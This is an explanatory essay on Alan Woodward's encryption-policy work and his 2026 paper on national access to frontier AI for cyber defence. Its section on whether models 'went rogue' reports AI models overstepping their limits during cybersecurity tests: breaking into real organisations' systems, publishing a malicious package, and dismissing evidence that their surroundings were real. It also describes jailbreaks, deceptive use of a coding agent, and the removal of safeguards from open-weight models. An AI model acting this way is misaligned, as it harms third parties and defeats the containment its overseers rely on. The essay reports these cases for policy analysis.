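A closer test came in 2025 with Apple's Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that extends end-to-end encryption to most of what a customer stores in iCloud, including photos, notes and backups. According to EPIC's *Apple Pulls Encrypted Cloud Services and Rejects United Kingdom Request* (2025), news broke on 7 February that the UK had demanded access to such data across Apple's customer base. Two members of the US Congress protested within a week. Apple refused, and on 21 February it stopped offering the setting to new users in Britain. Woodward's 2023 prediction had not allowed for Apple withdrawing the feature but staying in the country.

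In BBC News' *Apple pulls data protection tool after UK government security row*, Woodward called the withdrawal "an act of self harm" by the government. He said the government had achieved nothing but weaker security and privacy for British users. City AM's *Apple axes data protection tool after government security row* and Law Society of Ireland's *Apple pulls end-to-end encryption in Britain* used the phrase from the same comment.

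The remark leaves out a benefit to the government. Apple still encrypts the affected data but now holds the keys, so it can hand the data over when it receives a warrant. City AM also cited sources who said that the order would not have given blanket access, since officials would still have needed authorisation for each case. That answers a worry about police reading everything, but not Woodward's worry about thieves, whom the authorisation requirement would not stop. Silicon Republic's *Why did Apple pull its data protection tool from the UK?* (2025) noted that withdrawing the setting might not satisfy the order, which covered users worldwide.

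Apple challenged the order at the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance. In April 2025 the tribunal refused to keep the basic details of the case secret. In August the US director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for access to Americans' data. But in October the Financial Times reported that the Home Office had issued a new order limited to British users.

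### Putting numbers on the risk

Woodward (2026), in *Quantifying Compromise Risk in Exceptional Access Architectures Under Sparse and Indirect Evidence*, asked how likely it is that somebody breaks into an exceptional access system in a given year. He published the paper in June 2026 and released a risk assessment tool on the same subject that month. He does not call his results forecasts, because there is no public record of such break-ins to calibrate them against. He aimed to separate conclusions that hold under any reasonable assumptions from those that depend on the numbers chosen.

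The paper compares a phone network's interception system with a messaging platform. The interception system keeps the keys and the traffic in the same place, so a thief who gets one also gets the other. A messaging platform usually keeps them in separate systems, and the thief has to break into both.

Two incidents show the danger to phone networks. In 2004 and 2005 intruders used the interception equipment in Vodafone's Greek network to spy on more than 100 senior officials. In 2024 Chinese state hackers known as Salt Typhoon broke into the interception systems of at least nine US carriers and obtained a list of the government's wiretap targets. The evidence for messaging platforms is less direct, because no country has yet imposed exceptional access on them at scale.

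In one estimate, Woodward counts six serious breaches among about 50 comparable government systems over 13 years, or 0.92% per system per year. He then multiplies this by between 3 and 15, because spies would try harder to break into a system that opens other people's messages. A multiplier of 10 gives 8.8% a year, and the full range, which also allows for stricter counts of breaches, is 1.4% to 12.9%. He acknowledges that the multiplier is his own judgement.

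The count also includes breaches that don't meet the paper's own rule, under which each breached system should be a government system that holds encryption keys and is under a security, intelligence or infrastructure agency. Two of the six breaches were at private companies, RSA and SolarWinds, and a third was at the office that keeps US federal personnel records. Removing these three halves the rate to 0.46%, which is still within the range he considers.

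His worked example takes a different route. It gives each of four causes a minimum annual chance of leading to a breach.

| Cause | Phone network | Share that also succeeds on a platform | Messaging platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider | 1.5% | 51% | 0.77% |
| Unknown software flaw | 1.5% | 51% | 0.77% |
| Compromised supplier | 1.5% | 68.5% | 1.03% |
| Operating error | 1.0% | 44% | 0.44% |
| At least one of the four | 5.4% | | 3.0% |

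For the phone network, the chance of avoiding all four is 0.985 × 0.985 × 0.985 × 0.990, or 94.6%, which leaves 5.4%. The third column allows for the platform's separate systems. Woodward assumes that 55% of supplier breaches come through something both systems share, such as the process for building their software, so the separation doesn't help. In the other 45%, the thief has a 50% chance of reaching the messages and a 60% chance of finishing undetected, or 30% for both. The total is 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.30, or 68.5%. Over ten years, the annual figures compound to a 43% chance of at least one breach for the phone network and 26% for the platform.

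The arithmetic is sound, but the inputs are rough. Woodward supports the 1.5% figures with examples such as Snowden, but does not calculate them from data. The sum also assumes that the causes are independent, although one group of hackers might exploit several at once. He therefore ran a simulation that allows for coordinated campaigns. The typical annual risk was 4.0% for the phone network and 2.6% for the platform, but in one run out of 20 it exceeded 16.5% for the network and 17.4% for the platform. Separating keys from messages helps in ordinary years, but it helps much less against an attacker who gets into a login system that both share.

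His firmest conclusion is that exceptional access always raises the modelled risk. This follows almost directly from three assumptions: access gives attackers more targets, attracts more attackers and puts many people's keys in one place. The model has no term for better defences, which a government could require along with access. Woodward calls this the strongest counterargument the model omits. He answers that Salt Typhoon got into closely regulated carriers, and that the closely audited companies that issue websites' security certificates still had about half the breach rate of platforms. On that evidence, regulation might halve the risk but would not remove it.

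He expects three or four serious incidents among certificate companies between 2025 and 2030, and says that seeing none would be a reason to lower his estimates.

### All or nothing, or a matter of degree

The paper partly supports what Woodward told Muncaster. If access always adds risk, nobody can build a version that is perfectly safe in the right hands. But a risk of 3% to 5% a year is not "security for none", and whether it is worth taking depends on what access achieves. Woodward now asks under what conditions an access law would do more good than harm, but he does not estimate the benefits.

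The two positions are closer if the binary claim is about what happens after a breach. The risk of losing a master key can be higher or lower, but anyone who steals it may be able to read years of stored messages from every user. Woodward notes that a government that repeals an access law still can't get stolen keys back. This argument is strong against key escrow but weaker against Kleppmann's scheme, which would expose only what is on a suspect's devices.

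Woodward's own figures also show that the risk of a key being stolen depends heavily on how the system is designed. Suppose nine independent trustees each hold part of a key, any five can rebuild it, and each has a 5% chance of a breach in a given year. The chance that a thief gets five parts is about 0.003%. If a tenth of the risk comes from failures that hit all nine together, that chance rises to about 0.5%, still far below the 5.4% for a single operator. Woodward calls the reduction "unambiguous", but says nobody has worked out how such a system would cope with large numbers of warrants, or who the trustees should be.

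Equipment interference, the alternative he prefers, has its own risks, which the paper does not estimate. It often depends on software flaws that the agency keeps secret, so the flaws remain unfixed on everyone else's devices too. One of the six breaches he counts is the theft of the NSA's hacking tools, which were published from 2016 onwards. The WannaCry attack used one of these tools to spread around the world in 2017 and disrupted hospitals across England.

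## The 2026 paper on access to frontier AI and cyber defence

Finding software flaws like the one behind WannaCry used to take skilled people. By 2026 the best AI models could do much of this work, and in June the US government cut off foreign access to two of them. In *Sovereign by necessity*, a preprint posted in August, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) ask what countries without such models should do about it. Andrew Rogoyski is director of innovation at Surrey's Institute for People-Centred AI and has worked on British export controls for cyber technology. The University of Surrey's press release, *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026), summarises the paper but quotes neither author, so the paper's views are best attributed to both.

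### The order of 12 June 2026

The paper is about frontier AI, the largest and most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, released two, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive security work.

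Three days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign staff, from using either model. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide on 1 July. Mythos returned first to a group of US organisations.

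Woodward and Rogoyski write that the trigger was reportedly a way round the safeguards that exposed unrestricted cyber capabilities, such as finding unknown flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives a much milder account, in which Amazon researchers got Fable to identify some flaws and, in one case, to show how to exploit one. Every other model Anthropic tried, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. The company had an obvious interest in playing the matter down, but it named the models, so others could check. If its account is right, dependence on American models looks even riskier, because the government cut off whole countries over something small.

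Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, call the June 2026 controls the first US export control on an AI model rather than on chips. However, the Biden administration had issued a rule covering the most advanced closed models in January 2025, which the next administration rescinded before its main obligations took effect. The 2026 controls were new in that they cut off a service people were already using.

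### What AI can do for attackers and defenders

In September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its coding agent to spy on about thirty organisations. The group falsely told the model that the work was defensive testing, and used it for an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work. Only a few break-ins succeeded. The model's output also included made-up results, so people had to check it.

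Woodward and Rogoyski compare this with tests that the NCSC reported in March 2026. Over 18 months, the best public models had gone from making almost no progress on a simulated attack on a company network to completing more than half of it, at a cost of about £65 per full attempt, but none had finished. By July, four closed models, whose developers do not release the trained parameters, had completed a simulated attack on a company from start to finish.

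The July figure comes from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the British and American governments' AI testing bodies. Kimi K3 is an open-weight model from the Chinese firm Moonshot AI, so anyone with enough computing power can download its trained parameters (its weights) and run it.

| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|
| Full control gained through known browser flaws | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
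| Average progress through a 32-step simulated attack | step 17 | step 28.5 |
| Whole simulated attack completed | 1 attempt in 10 | 6 or 7 attempts in 10 |

The simulated network had no active defenders, and the testers gave each model a foothold inside it. They also switched off the American models' system-level safeguards, so ordinary customers would get less out of those models than the table suggests. Kimi K3 made only ten attempts, so its underlying success rate could be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. But it did succeed once, and Moonshot has since released the weights, as TechInformed reported, so nobody can now withdraw them.

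The same abilities help defenders. In July 2025 Google's Big Sleep agent found a critical flaw in SQLite, a widely used database engine, in time for it to be patched. Until then, only attackers had known about the flaw. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore compare a country without frontier models to an underfunded organisation that still uses old computers while its attackers have improved. They describe this more as a growing danger than an immediate one, because basic security failings still cause most successful break-ins.

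### Why most countries cannot train a rival

Woodward and Rogoyski argue that the June order showed that a foreign government can remove a model within days, without published criteria, and that the supplier can do nothing about it. Their closest parallel is Galileo, the navigation system that Europe built because it feared that Washington could one day cut it off from GPS. They add that AI companies depend on continued heavy investment and so could also fail commercially.

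Almost no country can afford the obvious remedy of training its own frontier model. The cost of hardware and energy for a leading training run has grown about 3.5-fold each year since 2020, and on that trend a single run will pass $1 billion by 2027. A cluster of 100,000 AI chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion and needs 130 to 180 megawatts of power. The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power for frontier AI.

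Better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given level of ability about every eight months, so matching a 2023 model in 2026 takes about one twenty-third of the original computing. But the cost of a frontier training run grows 3.5 times a year, or about 43 times over the same three years. A determined state can build last year's model, but the newest one becomes harder for it to match.

Even rich states depend on other countries for AI. The United Arab Emirates has reportedly put about $148 billion into AI since early 2024, but it still relies on American chips and has accepted American conditions, including limits on working with China.

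### Running models instead of training them

Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that states concentrate on what they call inference sovereignty. Inference means running a trained model, and a state has sovereignty over it if it can run models on computers it controls, regardless of who trained the models. The paper puts this first among four kinds of control that a state without a frontier developer could afford.

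| Form of sovereignty | What it involves | Indicative cost | Risk it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | Running open-weight or licensed models on nationally controlled computers, for government and critical infrastructure | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | A foreign government withdraws a model |
| Data and governance | National control of data, and legal power to audit AI systems in use | Modest, mainly legal and institutional | Foreigners can see sensitive data |
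| National models | Adapting open-weight models to national languages and priority subjects | Under $10 million per model | The market neglects local needs |
| Evaluation and talent | Independent tests of what models can do, and training for people to run them | Tens of millions of dollars a year | The country can't judge or use what it has |

The paper describes its costs as order-of-magnitude estimates and does not state how many users the spending would serve, but its other figures allow a rough check. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips to run it. At the paper's price for a large cluster, $30,000 to $50,000 per chip, one installation would cost about $2 million to $3 million. Excluding power and staff, $100 million would therefore buy 30 to 50 installations. That seems a plausible reserve for essential services, though not for a whole economy.

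They advise important organisations to use at least two suppliers, preferably from different countries, and to keep an open-weight model as a fallback. Organisations should store the weights on local computers, because a foreign government can close a download site or hosting service as easily as it closed Fable. They should also practise switching, so that a withdrawal like the one in June would leave them with a weaker model rather than none.

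The paper also recommends that governments negotiate guarantees of access, with published criteria, advance consultation and exemptions for allies. This is its weakest recommendation, because its explanation of Galileo, that assurances "are never fully credible", also applies to promises about AI. A state with something to withhold in return would be in a better position. The paper mentions Dutch chipmaking machines and Taiwanese chip factories but names no British equivalent.

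### The British example

Britain has strong AI researchers and long-established security agencies but no frontier developer of its own. DeepMind began in London, but the American company Alphabet owns it. The government has committed £2 billion to expand public computing power twentyfold by 2030. Capacity rose from about 2 to 21 exaFLOPS (a measure of calculations per second) within a year of its January 2025 plan. The government has also launched a £500 million investment programme for British AI firms and plans a £750 million supercomputer.

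Britain's largest public machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, draws about 5 megawatts, while one frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that Britain is buying the forms of sovereignty it can attain, and that the government does not claim more in its official documents. Industry has been less careful. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, published by the London defence think tank RUSI, reports that a coalition including BAE Systems and Thales UK has announced Britain's first "fully sovereign frontier AI model". If the coalition means to train it on a machine the size of Isambard-AI, it is wrong to call the model "frontier".

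### Can AI get past good basic security?

Woodward and Rogoyski write that AI exploits existing gaps on a larger scale but "does not yet create access where cyber-hygiene is sound". The attacks they reviewed exploited unpatched systems, default passwords and services left open to the internet. The NCSC similarly assessed that AI would improve existing techniques up to 2027 rather than create new kinds of attack. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore say that a poor country gets more protection from a pound spent on basic security than from one spent on training a model.

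But the paper also reports that a preview of Anthropic's most advanced model independently found critical flaws in every major operating system and browser. Updates cannot protect an organisation against a flaw the software's maker does not know about. The paper describes a test in which OpenAI's models found one such flaw and ended up inside another company's live systems. Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To “Get Ahead”* says that Google has disrupted the first campaign to use an AI-developed attack on an unknown flaw.

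The claim is therefore a fair description of most recorded attacks but hard to defend as a statement about what the best models can do. The spending advice is easier to defend. Limited permissions, separated networks and good monitoring restrict an intruder who enters through an unknown flaw, and the NCSC found that attacks by current models tend to be noisy. The case for patching is weaker, because patching works only if people fix flaws faster than attackers find them, and the authors suspect that AI is already finding flaws faster than people can fix them.

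### Had the models "gone rogue"?

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models, running with reduced safeguards in what it believed was an isolated test, had reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Much of the press said the models had gone rogue. Woodward and Rogoyski object that this description shifts responsibility away from the people who reduced the safeguards and failed to isolate the test. In their view, the models "did what they had been instructed to do". In the University of Surrey's *OpenAI cyber incident highlights need for stronger AI safeguards* (2026), Daniel Gardham, who had written with Woodward about SIM-swap fraud, also saw no evidence of malicious intent.

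When the paper appeared, Anthropic held a similar view of its own models. On 30 July 2026 it disclosed, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, that Claude models had broken into three organisations' systems during tests, and it treated these cases as closer to operational failures. In September it revised that judgement in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which added a fourth case. All four happened in exercises that were supposed to have no internet connection but did. Anthropic now called the behaviour misaligned, meaning that the models themselves had acted as they should not. It found that they had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on and had been reckless about harm.

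The worst case involved Mythos 5, which published a malicious package in a public software library. It kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, despite clear signs that they were real. When researchers reran parts of the test with stronger signs, the model still carried on unless the evidence was unambiguous.

Anthropic then recreated the situation in a simulation. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models about 30%. The models faced the same kind of test, so poor containment can't explain the difference. The test was simulated and used Anthropic's models rather than OpenAI's, but the result is strong evidence against the idea that such systems merely follow instructions wherever containment is weak.

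Woodward and Rogoyski are right about "rogue" if the word implies rebellion. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to hide anything, and it believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. But isolation is not always an option. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 again took unauthorised actions in a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, where testers had deliberately given it internet access. A country choosing a fallback model would need to test how the model behaves under pressure, but the paper's evaluation budget mentions only what models can do.

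### Objections and limits

Critics could reply that export controls on software always fail, as the American controls on encryption did in the 1990s. Woodward and Rogoyski agree that such controls may fail but expect this to happen slowly, and a country locked out for months would suffer in the meantime. The June withdrawal showed that access can be cut off, but it lasted 19 days, which was too short to show the damage a long one would do.

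The paper also considers whether AI's cyber abilities might level off, which would make an older model good enough for longer. It argues against this by noting that the best models completed nearly six times as many attack steps in early 2026 as 18 months before. It could have made a stronger case, because it concedes that models were "still failing at end-to-end operations" in the NCSC's tests, although the July assessment it also cites had already recorded several complete successes.

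June may have been an aberration, but they reply that governments tend to reuse a power once they have shown it works. Sobhan (2026) offers some support for this in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reporting that Washington had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. That makes two companies within a month, although limiting a new release is milder than cutting off existing users.

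The paper acknowledges its limits. It generalises from one withdrawal, and much of its evidence on AI-run attacks comes from one company's reports on misuse of its own product. Its cost figures are uncertain, and some come from a consultancy's website and blog posts. It also says little about small businesses, which it predicts will be the worst affected. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) has since added cases up to August 2026, but these come from the same company.

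### Chinese open-weight models after August

The paper argued that open-weight models were a better fallback than many people assumed, but also more vulnerable to political decisions. If Washington restricted Chinese models and asked its allies to do the same, a country's main supply and its fallback would both depend on the US government.

Both halves of the warning look sound so far. On 20 November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's China committee published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese models. According to Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, the report recommends keeping these models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. The recommendations, which also call for work with allies, come from the committees' Republican chairmen and are not law. Beijing may add its own restrictions,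 since the report says the Chinese government has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models.

The report also shows how quickly the models have improved. In September an American developer found that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese firm Zhipu could build complete cyber attacks at about the level of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The committees conclude that Chinese models are no longer "safely six months behind" in cyber security. Their example still shows a lag of about five months, but a model that far behind can now do more harm, especially since users can remove its safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

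For a dependent state, this makes both the fallback more useful and the threat more serious. In the autumn, intruders breached several large South Korean banks and other financial firms, reportedly using a Chinese AI tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. A government that has stored Kimi K3's weights can keep running them whatever the US or Chinese government decides, but it will be defending itself with a model from July 2026 against attackers who can download newer ones.
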